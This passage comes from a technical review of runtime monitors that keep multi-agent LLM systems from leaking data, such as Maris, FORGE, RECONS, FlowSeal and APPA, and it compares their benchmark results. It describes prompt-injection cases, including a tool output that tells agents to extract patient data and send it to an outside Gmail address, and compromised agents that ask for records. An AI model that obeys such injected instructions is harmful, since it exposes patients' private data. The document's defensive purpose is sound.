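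send_patient_query_results("data_analyst", "epidemiologist", "P0006", "Vania595", "555-187-3622")
send_patient_query_results("data_analyst", "outreach", "P0006", "Vania595", "555-187-3622")
```

The expansion lets MonPoly check a complicated message with a simple formula. Each predicate names one recipient and one patient, so MonPoly does not need to process a list or determine who is in the chat. The disadvantage is that a message can produce many predicates. The same report would produce 360 with ten agents in the chat.

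Negating the rule is necessary because of how MonPoly reports results. Given a formula with variables, it returns the values that make the formula true. A policy rule should be true almost all the time, so a list of the cases that satisfy it would be useless and possibly infinite. The flow rule for the Epidemiologist begins with `NOT`, so its negation is the same formula without that word:

```
send_patient_query_results(from, "epidemiologist", patient_id, first_name, phone)
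```

The values that make this formula true identify the forbidden deliveries. MonPoly returns 40 results for this rule and 40 for the matching rule about the Supervisor. The other 40 predicates are for the Outreach agent and break neither rule. Each result contains the sender and the patient's details, and each rule names a recipient, so Maris can identify which copies contain forbidden data.

Rules about time work the same way. If the latest database query ran 4,000 seconds before an outreach message, the negated freshness rule is true for that message, and MonPoly returns the message as a violation.

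Maris has to add an event to the log before it can check that event, but later checks should not treat a blocked message as delivered. For example, if a later check depends on whether the Outreach agent received a patient's record in the past hour, a blocked delivery must not count as receipt. The monitor therefore has to remove blocked events from the log or record them as a different kind of event.

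MonPoly always produces the same verdict for the same log and rule. Errors come from the rule, the message format or the parser. Developers should, for example, test how the parser handles an empty patient list. If it creates one predicate for each patient, a message with an empty list and a record pasted into a text field might produce no predicates, so MonPoly would have nothing to check.

### Tracing what influenced an action

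FORGE bases its decision on the graph of earlier events, in which edges show what may have influenced what. When an agent attempts an action such as sending an email, FORGE follows this procedure:

1. It identifies the message that led to the action.
2. It waits until the policy engine's copy of the graph includes everything that this message depends on.
3. It collects facts about the action, such as the tool and its arguments, about the identity behind the request, and about the relevant part of the graph.
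4. It applies the Datalog rules to these facts.
5. It allows or blocks the action according to the result. After a denial, it also returns the reason to the agent.

The wait in the second step keeps FORGE from allowing a forbidden message because a relevant event arrived late. In the example of the vendor's document, the agent reads a secret file and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE records events in one component and makes decisions in another, so the record of the file read could arrive after the request to send the email. Without that record, the email would have only the "untrusted" label. The rule denies an email only if it has both labels, so under a permissive default the secret would be sent.

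Palumbo and colleagues prevent this by numbering every update to the graph. Each request for a decision carries the number of the update it needs, and the policy engine does not answer until it has processed that update. This works only if each hook finishes recording its events before other parts of the system can use them. Suppose a hospital tool starts several database lookups at once and passes on each result as soon as it arrives. If the individual lookups have no hooks, an agent could act on a result that the graph does not yet contain.

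An agent could claim to be someone else, so the policy engine checks a certificate, login token or access key for each request instead of relying on a name the agent supplies. If the check fails, the engine rejects the request.

FORGE can be more cautious than necessary because of how it records user messages. A new message from a user has no cause inside the system, so FORGE records it as depending on the last message the user could read. If the agent's last reply had the "untrusted" label, the user's next request would inherit it, even if the request had nothing to do with that reply. In a long conversation, one suspicious document could affect many later actions. A rule that also checks whether the user named the destination, as Palumbo and colleagues' more detailed policy does, reduces the harm because the label alone does not block anything.

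Because provenance ignores the content of a message, FORGE cannot detect when a message that depends on a secret file reveals nothing from it. If the Analyst reads 40 patient records and reports only that there were 40, a simple provenance rule would give the report the same label as the records. The hospital would have to combine provenance with a typed message for counts, or with a model that reads the text.

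### How long the decision takes

The first Maris design added an average of 2.5, 41 and 81 seconds per task in its three test suites. Most of that time presumably went to the detector, since it reads every message that falls under a rule. The Analyst's report falls under three rules in the hospital manifest, one for each forbidden recipient, so the detector may read the same text three times. If a rule requires masking, a second model then rewrites the message.

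*Jev-Guard* (2026) also compared two ways to check the actions of an agent that used workspace, banking, travel and Slack tools. A language model that judged each proposed action took an average of 4.80 seconds per normal task, while a guard that routes actions through an editable tree of policies took 1.33 seconds. Neither let an attacker achieve a complete goal. The language model raised fewer false alarms, blocking three actions across three of the 64 normal tasks, while the faster guard blocked 25 actions across ten. The agent completed 89.1% of normal tasks with the language model and 79.7% with the faster guard.

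The second Maris design decides without a language model and is much faster. Cui and colleagues timed it on ten runs of each suite.

| Suite | Checks per task | Enforcement time per task | Time per check | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptiGuide | 3 | 45 ms | About 15 ms | 1.1% |
| Hospital | 14 | 322 ms | About 23 ms | 5.0% |
| Travel | 61 | 2,063 ms | About 34 ms | 9.3% |

MonPoly accounts for nearly all the enforcement time. Validating and parsing the messages took less than a millisecond per task. The average over the three suites is 810 milliseconds, but the paper gives 946 milliseconds in its text and does not explain the difference. Tasks took an average of 1.13 seconds longer than with ordinary AG2. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the longer prompts that tell agents how to format their messages.

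These figures are for a run in which the agents never produced an invalid message, so no retries were necessary. The researchers also chose settings to avoid violations that could leave a task unfinished. A hospital with weaker models or more violations would have longer delays, because each retry requires another full model call.

Cui and colleagues also changed the test suites between the two designs, including the hospital team and its tools, so the ratio of the two delays isn't a fair measure of the speedup. But the gap between tens of seconds and about one second is so large that the changed suites probably don't explain all of it.

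The time per check more than doubled from the smallest suite to the largest. The suites have different rules, which may explain part of the increase. Another likely reason is that Maris replays the event log when it checks a rule about the past, so each check reads more than the one before. If the Analyst sends ten reports of 120 predicates each, the first check reads 120 predicates and the tenth reads 1,200. The ten checks read 6,600 predicates in total, although the log contains only 1,200. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Maris also replays the log for flow rules.

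Deleting events that no rule needs anymore would keep the log short. Maris could also leave MonPoly running and give it only the new events, since MonPoly can process a log as it grows. Withdrawing a blocked event would then be harder, because MonPoly would already have recorded it.

FORGE's decisions are faster still. With 32 agents running at once on airline customer-service tasks, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor, including the wait for the graph, and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. In a separate test with recorded requests and an unchanging graph, the monitor made about 24,000 decisions per second. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that long sessions would benefit from a Datalog engine that updates its earlier conclusions instead of deriving them again for each request.

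For teams of language-model agents, the difference between 0.2 and 34 milliseconds rarely matters, because an agent usually takes seconds to write a message. A detector that takes seconds per check would add a noticeable delay, especially in a group chat, where one broadcast can trigger several checks.

### Matching the method to the message

The hospital can use more than one method, because its messages differ in how much structure they have and in whether their content shows that they break a rule.

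| Message or action | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Analyst's query result | Typed message and MonPoly | Each kind of data has its own field |
| A patient ID in a text field | Regular expression | The ID always has the same format |
| A draft text message to a patient | Language model | Names and conditions can appear in any wording |
| An email to an outside address | Provenance rule | The text may not show that it came from patient records |

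A single rule may also need two kinds of check. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a company that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the two dates, so paying for a model call would be wasteful. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, and a program that searched for the word "conflict" would approve every disclosure that contained the word. Similarly, the hospital could use MonPoly to check whether the patient data is less than an hour old and a language model to check whether a draft reveals another patient's diagnosis.

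The fast checks should run first, because if MonPoly finds that the recipient is not allowed to have the record, a language model doesn't need to check the same copy. A message that passes the typed rules may still contain private data in a text field, so the language model should read those fields. The monitor should treat the message as a violation if any check finds one. This catches more leaks than any single check, but it also combines the checks' false alarms.

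The hospital can reduce its use of the language model by replacing common free-text exchanges with typed messages. For instance, the Outreach agent sometimes has to ask the Analyst about a record that has no phone number. A "missing data" message with a patient ID and a choice of field names would cover that question, and MonPoly could check it in milliseconds without the language model.

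## Choosing what happens to a message that breaks a rule

When the monitor finds a violation, it can block the message, remove part of it, or deliver it and record the problem. This choice determines how much data leaks and whether the agents can still finish their task.

### Block, mask and warn

Suppose the Data Analyst sends a message about two patients to the hospital group chat. The message contains a task identifier, a count, and a list with each patient's ID, first name and phone number. The Outreach agent is allowed to see all of this, so it receives the complete message whatever the policy does to the other copies. The table shows what happens to the Supervisor's copy under each action in the second Maris design.

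| Action | What the Supervisor receives | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | Wait, or ask the Analyst again |
| Mask | The task identifier, a count of 2, and two records with `[MASKED]` in each personal field | Tell the Outreach agent to start |
| Warn | The complete message | Anything, including repeating the phone numbers in its next message |

Masking suits the Supervisor because it coordinates the work and needs confirmation that the query succeeded. If the monitor blocked the Supervisor's copy, the Supervisor might request the report again, and the monitor would block that one too. Blocking the Epidemiologist's copy does no harm because the Epidemiologist has already finished its part.

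A mask rule hides only the fields it lists. The sample rule that Cui and colleagues published lists just the phone number, so the hospital would have to add the name and patient ID.

Warning logs the violation but lets the message through unchanged, so the hospital learns about the leak only after the Supervisor has the data. Warning is mainly useful for testing a new rule on invented patients, because the developer can count the false alarms without interrupting the agents.

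Masking helps only if the rest of the action is acceptable. When an action breaks the freshness rule, for example, the problem is the age of the database query. Masking a field in the message wouldn't fix that, so the monitor has to block the whole action.

"Block" has a slightly different meaning in AG2's safeguards. They deliver a notice in place of the content, so the recipient at least learns that something is missing.

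### When blocking removes too much

A log in AG2's guide shows how blocking a message can also stop legitimate work. The Outreach agent calls a tool to draft appointment reminders for two invented patients. For each patient, the tool returns a greeting followed by an instruction to extract the patient data and send it to a Gmail address. A language model detects the prompt injection, and the safeguard replaces both results, including the greetings, with a notice about malicious tool output. The Planner has instructions to end the task after any violation, so it writes "TERMINATE", and the run ends without a text message for either patient.

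The run without safeguards also ends with "TERMINATE", so that word alone does not show that anything went wrong. The Outreach agent produces two drafts in that run, but has only two notices in the run with safeguards. The agents in the example have no tool for sending email, so they could not have obeyed the injected instruction. Blocking therefore lost two drafts and prevented no leak in this run, though it could have prevented a serious one in a team with email access.

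Masking would have kept "Hello John Smith, we hope you're doing well", which the hospital could have completed and sent. But the monitor would have had to find exactly where the injected text began and ended. One of the guide's sample patterns matches the phrase "IMPORTANT: EXTRACT PATIENT DATA" and the attacker's address, so it would miss the same instruction worded differently. A language model could remove a wider range of instructions, but it would have to read them and might follow them or remove only part of them.

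Even perfect masking would leave the rest of the text from a tool that had just attacked the team. The greeting could include a false phone number for the clinic, and a check for injected instructions would probably not flag it. Blocking was therefore sensible, but it did not have to end the task. The Outreach agent could have put each patient's name into a reminder the hospital had written in advance. To allow this, the developer would have to instruct the Planner to look for another way to finish before giving up.

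### Transformations for different kinds of data

A fixed placeholder often removes more information than necessary. If every patient becomes `[MASKED]`, the Supervisor cannot tell the Outreach agent which patient has no phone number. Ogundoyin and Ikram's sanitizer, RECONS, instead chooses a transformation based on the kind of value.

| Kind of value | Transformation | What later steps can still use |
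|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as account numbers | Format-preserving encryption | The format, and the original value with the key |
| Names and addresses | Pseudonyms | Whether two messages concern the same person |
| Amounts | Calibrated noise | The approximate size |
| Diagnoses and other facts that depend on context | Rewriting | The general point |

Format-preserving encryption turns a ten-digit number into a different ten-digit number, so a tool that requires ten digits still accepts it, and a later step that has the key can recover the original. In a test on 45 values, Ogundoyin and Ikram recovered all of them, and 41 kept their original length. Short numbers such as three-digit credit scores are a problem because there are too few of them for the encryption algorithm. The encrypted score came out longer, and an early version of RECONS cut it back to three digits. This made the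 original impossible to recover, so the researchers now keep the longer result. The hospital's four-digit patient IDs might have the same problem.

Encrypting a phone number carries a different risk, because a ten-digit result looks like a real number and may belong to a stranger. If the recipient could call or text the number, a visible placeholder is safer.

RECONS uses a secret key to replace each name with a pseudonym, and the same name always gets the same pseudonym. If "Vania595" becomes "Patient K" in every message, the Supervisor can write that Patient K has no phone number. The monitor could keep a table of pseudonyms and restore the real name in the Outreach agent's copy. Because the pseudonym stays the same, facts about Patient K accumulate over time, and together they may identify the person.

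Noise is useful when a recipient needs only a rough figure. In the supply-chain application OptiGuide, for instance, a planner might need to know roughly what a supplier charges. RECONS adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, in which large errors are exponentially rarer than small ones:

```
P(|error| > t) = e^(-t/b)
```

The developer chooses the scale, b. If b is $1,000, the noisy figure for a cost of $63,000 will be off by more than $3,000 only about 5% of the time. The scale also determines how much the recipient can infer. If two possible true costs differ by d, either one is at most e^(d/b) times as likely as the other to produce a given noisy figure. For costs $500 apart, that factor is about 1.6, so the noisy figure is weak evidence about which is correct. A difference of $10,000 would still be obvious. The monitor should reuse the same noisy figure each time, because a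 recipient who got fresh noise with every message could average the figures to estimate the true cost. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested this method only on synthetic amounts, since none of the values in their scenarios needed it.

Facts such as diagnoses are the hardest to transform because their meaning is what makes them sensitive. RECONS has a language model rewrite the passage, and a detector then checks whether the protected fact is still recognizable. After three failed attempts, RECONS removes the passage. In a test of 35 passages, 27 passed on the first attempt, and the other eight failed all three. The detector can be strict, and it still counted a disclosure when the model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter".

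In the full evaluation, the detector also made the opposite mistake, approving some rewrites that contained the protected value word for word. Ogundoyin and Ikram added an ordinary text search to catch these copies, which reduced the number of transformed values still flagged in the final evaluation from 67 to 7.

Replacing the encryption, pseudonyms and rewriting with plain redaction hardly changed the amount of leaked data. A developer should therefore choose a transformation based on what it lets later agents do. If the recipient will never use the value, a placeholder is simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

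### What to tell the sender

An agent that gets no explanation for a blocked message may send it again. Useful feedback identifies a permitted next step. After a freshness violation, for example, the monitor could tell the Outreach agent to have the Analyst repeat the query. If the Analyst tried to send patient records to the Supervisor, the monitor could suggest sending only the count.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such guidance in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Their monitor, FlowSeal, protects the data of people whose personal assistant has access to email and documents. When FlowSeal blocks a message, it points the agent to a function for requesting permission and discourages retrying. The researchers removed this guidance, along with the part of the agent's prompt that explains the rules. Under one type of attack, the share of sensitive items that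 leaked rose from 0.5% to 8.8%. The agent's success rate on legitimate tasks barely changed, rising from 72.4% to 74.4%. A likely explanation for the increase in leaks is that an agent given the rules writes fewer risky messages, so the monitor has fewer chances to miss one.

Retries increase the number of model calls. Under attack, an agent with FlowSeal averaged 57.1 calls per run, compared with 46.7 without any defense, because it often had to revise blocked messages. The monitor should also limit retries for security, because if a language model does the checking, each new wording gives it another chance to make a mistake.

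A specific refusal can itself reveal that protected data exists, so any notice that reaches an unauthorized party should be as general as possible.

### Finding a permitted route

Feedback only helps if the agent has a permitted way to continue. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that searches for one. APPA, short for Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra, is designed for a single agent with tools, but its method would also work for the Data Analyst.

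APPA gives the agent's conversation a label with two parts, the set R of parties who may receive its contents and a trust level t. When the agent reads something new, APPA keeps only the readers that both labels allow and the lower of the two trust levels:

```
(R, t) combined with (R', t') = (R ∩ R', min(t, t'))
```

For the Analyst, the label might change like this:

| Event | Permitted readers | Trust level |
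|---|---|---|
| The task begins | All four agents | Trusted |
| The Analyst reads patient records | Data Analyst, Outreach agent | Trusted |
| The Analyst reads an outside web page | Data Analyst, Outreach agent | Suspicious |

After reading the records, the Analyst can no longer send the Supervisor anything, not even a message that it found 40 patients. Reading more data cannot fix this, because the set of readers can only shrink. If the monitor could only block messages, the Supervisor would never learn that the query had finished.

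APPA therefore responds to a blocked action with a list of the routes that the policy allows:

- **Approval:** An authority can approve the action. The authority may be a person, a program or another language model, and the policy limits what it may approve. The approval covers one exact action, and the label stays the same.
- **Transformation:** A trusted program can produce a version with a less restrictive label, for example by removing personal details.
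- **Missing step:** If the rule requires an earlier action, the agent can carry it out. In one test scenario, the agent must log a clearance before it emails contract terms to a client.
- **Child branch:** The agent can read the data in a temporary copy of its conversation, which has its own label.

A child branch would solve the Analyst's problem with the count. Before the branch reads any records, the Analyst specifies that the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 10,000. The branch runs the query and returns 40, and APPA discards the rest of the branch's conversation. The original conversation never contained the records, so its label does not shrink. The Analyst can pass the number to the Supervisor only if the policy also states that a count from patient records is safe for other readers.

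That decision needs some care because APPA checks only the form of the answer. An injected instruction could make the branch return a false count, or the last four digits of a patient's phone number, which fit in the same range.

APPA also checks actions that read and send data in a single step. Another test scenario includes a tool that reads a confidential financial document and emails it to an outside lawyer. The agent has not read the document when it calls the tool, so its current label would permit the email. APPA adds the restrictions listed in the tool's description to the label, then blocks the call before the tool reads anything. It checks the label again when a tool returns its result, in case the description was wrong.

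Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing security benchmark, and 20 office workflows of their own called Bench-Corp. Many of the workflows require the agent to read confidential data and then do ordinary work, such as sending a company-wide email. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA. The agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks, depending on the model and prompt. With permissive policies, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the Bench-Corp tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded.

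The researchers then removed parts of APPA to measure how much the recovery routes contributed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the list of suggested routes. No attack succeeded against either reduced version, so the recovery features made the system more useful without making it less secure.

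These results are limited because Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to test APPA's own features, and the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs. The benchmark also provides little evidence about FIDES, an information-flow system from Microsoft researchers. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the tasks, far fewer than APPA, but their policies did not include several of the benchmark's requirements, such as the exact recipients of each message.

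### Releasing data after a check or with consent

Declassification is the deliberate release of information that a label would otherwise block, as in APPA's approvals and transformations. FlowSeal instead uses the term for a check of whether a message contains any protected information.

Once an agent has read a protected record, FlowSeal treats everything the agent writes as possibly based on that record. It delivers messages to recipients on a trusted list and blocks messages to those on a forbidden list. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records. This model does not receive the agent's conversation and can answer only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It should answer "SAFE" only if nothing in the message could have come from the records. An agent that has read a medical file can therefore still send a thank-you note, but the check does not authorize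 it to share the file.

When Shim and colleagues replaced this model with an automatic "BLOCKED", the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell from 72.4% to zero. An automatic "SAFE" raised success to 79.4%, but 24.9% of the sensitive items then leaked under attack.

To share a protected record, the agent has to request consent from the data's owner, specifying the records, recipient, purpose and channel. The owner approves or denies the request. If a summary draws on two people's records, the agent needs permission for both. After an approval, FlowSeal returns the content that the agent may deliver.

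FlowSeal's agent often failed to share data even when the owner was willing. In one test, the requests were legitimate and the owners had instructions to agree if asked, but the agent shared only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with other defenses. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the agent asked about a quarter less often than the others, while its sharing was lower by about half or more. A hospital that adopted this method should test permitted sharing as thoroughly as it tests leaks.

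Systems also differ in how much an approval covers. In APPA, it covers a single action. In FlowSeal's formal definition, it moves the recipient onto the trusted list, and agents may always write to anyone on that list. A developer should make sure that consent to share one record does not also permit sharing all the others.

The hospital could not ask every patient before every text message, and people who get too many approval requests tend to approve them without reading. It makes more sense to record each patient's consent to outreach once and ask again only for a new recipient or purpose, such as a research partner that wants to contact the same patients.

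### Choosing an action

The table applies these options to the hospital team, with one example from OptiGuide.

| Kind of data | Does the recipient need it? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Names and phone numbers for the Outreach agent | Yes | Deliver unchanged |
| Phone numbers for the Supervisor | No, but it needs the rest of the report | Mask |
| Patient records for the Epidemiologist | No, and its work is finished | Block |
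| Names for the Supervisor | Only to tell patients apart | Replace with pseudonyms |
| Account numbers for a tool that checks their format | Only the format | Use format-preserving encryption |
| Supplier costs for a planner in OptiGuide | Only roughly | Add calibrated noise |
| A diagnosis in a note to the Supervisor | Only the general point | Rewrite, or remove if the rewrite fails the check |
| The number of patients found | Yes, without the records | Send a typed count or use a child branch |
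| Patient records from a query more than an hour old | Yes, but in a current version | Block, and tell the sender to repeat the query |
| Patient records for a new purpose or outside partner | Possibly | Block until the patient or an authorized person approves |
| A tool result with injected instructions | Only the harmless part | Block, and use a prepared text |

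## Measuring leakage and task completion together

A useful test has to measure, on the same tasks, both how often forbidden data gets through and how often the agents still complete the task. If it measured only one, a monitor could do well by blocking every message, which prevents all leaks, or by blocking none, which disrupts no tasks.

### Policy violation rate and task success rate

Cui and colleagues evaluate Maris with two rates. For a set of test tasks Q, they are:

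```
policy violation rate = tasks in Q with at least one violation / all tasks in Q
task success rate     = tasks in Q with the expected result    / all tasks in Q
```

A violation occurs when forbidden data reaches an agent, or when the monitor fails to stop an action that breaks a rule about time or consent. The violation rate counts tasks, so a task that leaks one phone number and a task that leaks 40 records each count as one violation.

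The most informative single figure is the share of tasks that the agents completed without a violation. Computing it requires scoring each task on both counts, because separate completion and leakage rates do not show how the outcomes overlap. Suppose 80% of the hospital's campaigns succeed and 20% leak patient data. The share that succeeded without a leak could be anywhere from 60%, if every leak happened in a successful campaign, to 80%, if every leak happened in a failed one.

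A low leak rate can also mean that agents are working badly. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 scenarios on eight frameworks and checked whether the names, phone numbers and other identifiers that agents passed on were correct. On AutoGen, the leak rate was 43.4%, and 87% of the identifiers were correct. On LlamaIndex, the leak rate was 0.5%, but only 36% of the identifiers were correct. The gap between the leakiest frameworks and the others remained when the researchers counted only exact values, so wrong values did not explain it. Still, a team of hospital agents that garbled phone numbers would leak fewer real ones but would also send text messages to the wrong people.

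### What the Maris tests found

Cui and colleagues tested the first Maris design on 50 generated queries in each of the hospital, OptiGuide and travel agency suites. The tests covered agents' exchanges with one another and with tools, users and language models. With Maris, no attack obtained the protected data, and task success remained high.

The tests of the second design used 20 tasks per suite, with GPT-4o-mini behind every agent. In the data-sharing tests, one agent was compromised. A passive attacker only recorded the messages it received, while an active one also sent prompt injections asking for data. To test the rules about time and consent, a simulator changed the event log so that the action would break the rule.

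| Suite and requirement | Test | Violations without Maris | Violations with Maris | Task success with Maris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: no patient details for the Epidemiologist | Passive attacker | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospital: no patient details for the Epidemiologist | Active attacker | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospital: patient query within the last hour | Sending time shifted | Not reported | 0% | Not applicable |
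| OptiGuide: supplier consent | Consent revoked | Not reported | 0% | Not applicable |
| Travel: no flight customer data for the Hotel Agent | Passive attacker | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel: no flight customer data for the Hotel Agent | Active attacker | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel: customer consent for analytics | Consent removed | Not reported | 0% | Not applicable |

These are good results, but 20 tasks is a small sample. If the true violation rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of 20 clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^20. This chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so zero violations in 20 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 14%. For the 50 queries per suite in the first design's tests, the limit is about 6%. By the same calculation, a system that fails 14% of the time could still succeed on all 20 tasks.

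The sample size matters most for the first design, because its language-model detector can make a mistake on any new wording. In the second design, MonPoly gives the same verdict whenever the same kind of message goes to the same recipient, so 20 campaigns in which the Data Analyst sends the same type of report are close to one test repeated 20 times. For this design, it would be more useful to know how many message types, text fields and routes the tests covered, because the remaining risk is in the ones they never used.

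The results of the active attacks are hard to interpret. Without Maris, the active attacker in the hospital obtained patient data in one fewer task than the passive attacker. The group chat was already delivering the records to the Epidemiologist, so asking for them added nothing. The baseline does not show how often a request would have worked on its own, and the other agents might have refused some requests even without a monitor.

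The 100% success rates are also less impressive because the agents didn't need the data that Maris withheld. The Epidemiologist has no use for a phone number, and the Hotel Agent can book a room without the customer's passport number. The tests show that masking, blocking and typed messages did not break the workflow, but they don't cover cases where an agent needs part of the data that a rule forbids.

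Every test case for time and consent was a violation, so a faulty rule that blocked all outreach messages would also have scored 0%. To rule this out, Cui and colleagues would have to report success with the freshness rule on and a recent query in the log. They report 100% success for the same hospital queries, but without any policy. Their timing runs avoided violations that could leave a task unfinished, which suggests that the rules let ordinary work through, although they report no success rate for those runs.

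For the travel suite's consent rule, the paper's table lists task success as not applicable, while the text reports 100%. The 100% refers to the flight and hotel bookings, which the agents finish before any analysis begins. Blocking the analysis could not have affected them, so neither result shows whether the Analytic Agent can do its work when the customer consents.

### What redaction costs

Some tests include tasks that require agents to share sensitive data. For AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues built an interceptor that masks fields in messages and shared memory unless the scenario lists them as permitted for that channel. They ran 120 scenarios on CrewAI and LangChain, with and without the interceptor.

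| Measure | Without interceptor | With interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in messages and memory | 31.5% | 2.4% |
| Leaks in the final output | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Task success | 78.6% | 73.9% |

Task success fell by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2). Most of the loss came from scenarios where the agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

Stricter settings reduce task success much more. In a separate analysis of 50 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task success dropped to between 35% and 65%. Ogundoyin and Ikram misread this result as a drop of 30 to 65 points. The original reports the level of success that remained and gives no baseline for those 50 scenarios. If the baseline was near the 78.6% of the interceptor test, the loss was roughly 14 to 44 points.

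MAGPIE, a benchmark by Juneja and colleagues (2025), makes this conflict part of the task. Agents negotiate using private facts that are needed for a solution, so each agent has to disclose enough to solve the task without disclosing everything. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that leakage in MAGPIE reached 56%, even though the agents were explicitly told not to disclose the data. Because this figure measures how well agents followed that instruction, it does not show how well a reference monitor would do on the same tasks.

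The hospital could face a similar problem. Suppose it has ten screening appointments and the Supervisor must offer them to the patients at highest risk. The ranking depends on medical records that the Supervisor is not allowed to receive, so masking every medical detail would make the task impossible. A good policy would let the Analyst send a pseudonym and a priority from 1 to 3 for each patient. None of the published Maris tasks requires this kind of partial disclosure.

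### Keeping what the policy permits

RECONS, Ogundoyin and Ikram's sanitizer, is meant to avoid the drawbacks of redaction by changing a value only if its recipient is not authorized to have it. They tested it on each of 405 scenarios in six arrangements of agents, for a total of 2,430 runs. Protected values appeared 34,884 times in these runs, and the recipient was authorized to have the value in 303 of those cases. They compared RECONS with Presidio, an open-source tool that detects fixed types of personal data, and with redaction of everything the detector found.

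| Method | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Authorized disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS left about as much forbidden data in place as blanket redaction did, but preserved far more of the authorized data. The 0.0% in the first row is hard to explain, because a system that removes nothing should keep every authorized disclosure.

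The comparison of authorized disclosures rests on little evidence, because the difference between RECONS and blanket redaction comes mainly from the ten scenarios that contained any data the agents were allowed to disclose. A simpler version of RECONS, which used a list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient, kept 100% of the authorized disclosures and let through 29.81% of the forbidden ones. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore came from having a list of permitted data. Checking the recipient reduced leakage by only about half a percentage point in this test.

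Most of the remaining leaks came from missed detections, not from the policy. RECONS left 10,116 forbidden disclosures, and its detector had never flagged the value in 95.5% of them. In the other 4.5%, RECONS detected the value on a channel such as a tool input but could not identify a recipient. Leakage was 17.6% for names and addresses, 23.3% for identifiers and other values with a fixed format, and 55.7% for context-dependent facts such as diagnoses.

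Adding a recognizer for a specific format can greatly improve detection of structured data. During development, adding one for local phone numbers raised the share the detector found from 19.6% to 99.3%. No such recognizer exists for a diagnosis that an agent describes in its own words. This contrast supports the second Maris design's use of typed messages, at least for data that fits into fields.

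RECONS's 29.25% and Maris's 0% are not comparable, because Ogundoyin and Ikram count every appearance of a protected value, while Cui and colleagues count tasks with at least one leak. RECONS had about 14 forbidden disclosures per run before sanitizing. If nearly a third of them remained, a large share of runs probably still had at least one leak, and RECONS's policy violation rate would be much higher than 29%.

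Ogundoyin and Ikram did not measure task success. They used an automatic score of how well messages kept their meaning, on a sample of 120 cases, and blanket redaction scored higher, 99.3% to 83.5%. They do not consider this evidence that redaction is more useful. A message can still read well after a tool removes the phone number from it, but the Outreach agent can't send a text without that number. A test has to check whether the agents completed the task, because message quality is a poor substitute.

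### Why enforcement can lower or raise success

Palumbo and colleagues found effects in both directions with FORGE, their provenance-based monitor. One of their tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool outputs may contain injected instructions. They ran a GPT-4o agent on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 task-attack combinations, and repeated the set five times. In every configuration shown here, the agent received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

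| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Reminder and tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Reminder and FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| Reminder and FORGE with FIDES rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The tool filter has a language model choose which tools the agent may use, based on the user's request. FIDES, the information-flow system from Microsoft researchers, is stricter and forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, even if the user requested that action. FORGE's own provenance rules apply to each action individually and allow it if the user asked for its effect and the destination is acceptable. This distinction nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with almost no change in security.

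The provenance rules still reduced success on ordinary tasks by about 21 points compared with the reminder alone. Under attack, the loss was only about 9 points, because attacks also disrupt an agent without a monitor. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much damage a leak would do. The tool filter let through more than three times as many attacks as the provenance rules did, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks was 11 points higher.

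The attack figures also depend on what counts as a success. AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's action, even if FORGE blocks it. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded attempts that FORGE had blocked completely, the attack success rate for the provenance rules fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The lower rate is a better measure of harm, but the higher one is also useful because it includes agents that followed an injected instruction and were blocked.

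These results also show why it helps to score both outcomes on every run. With the reminder alone, the agent both completed the task and resisted the attack in between 58.4% and 72.5% of attacked runs, depending on how the two outcomes overlapped. With provenance rules, it did both in between 62.9% and 63.8%. Because the ranges overlap, the published rates are not enough to determine which defense more often achieved both outcomes under attack.

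Enforcement raised success on an airline's customer-service tasks. Palumbo and colleagues gave three models the airline's policy in their prompts and ran 50 tasks four times each, with and without FORGE. The table shows the average success rate and the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts.

| Model | Average success without FORGE | Average success with FORGE | All four attempts without FORGE | All four attempts with FORGE |
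|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
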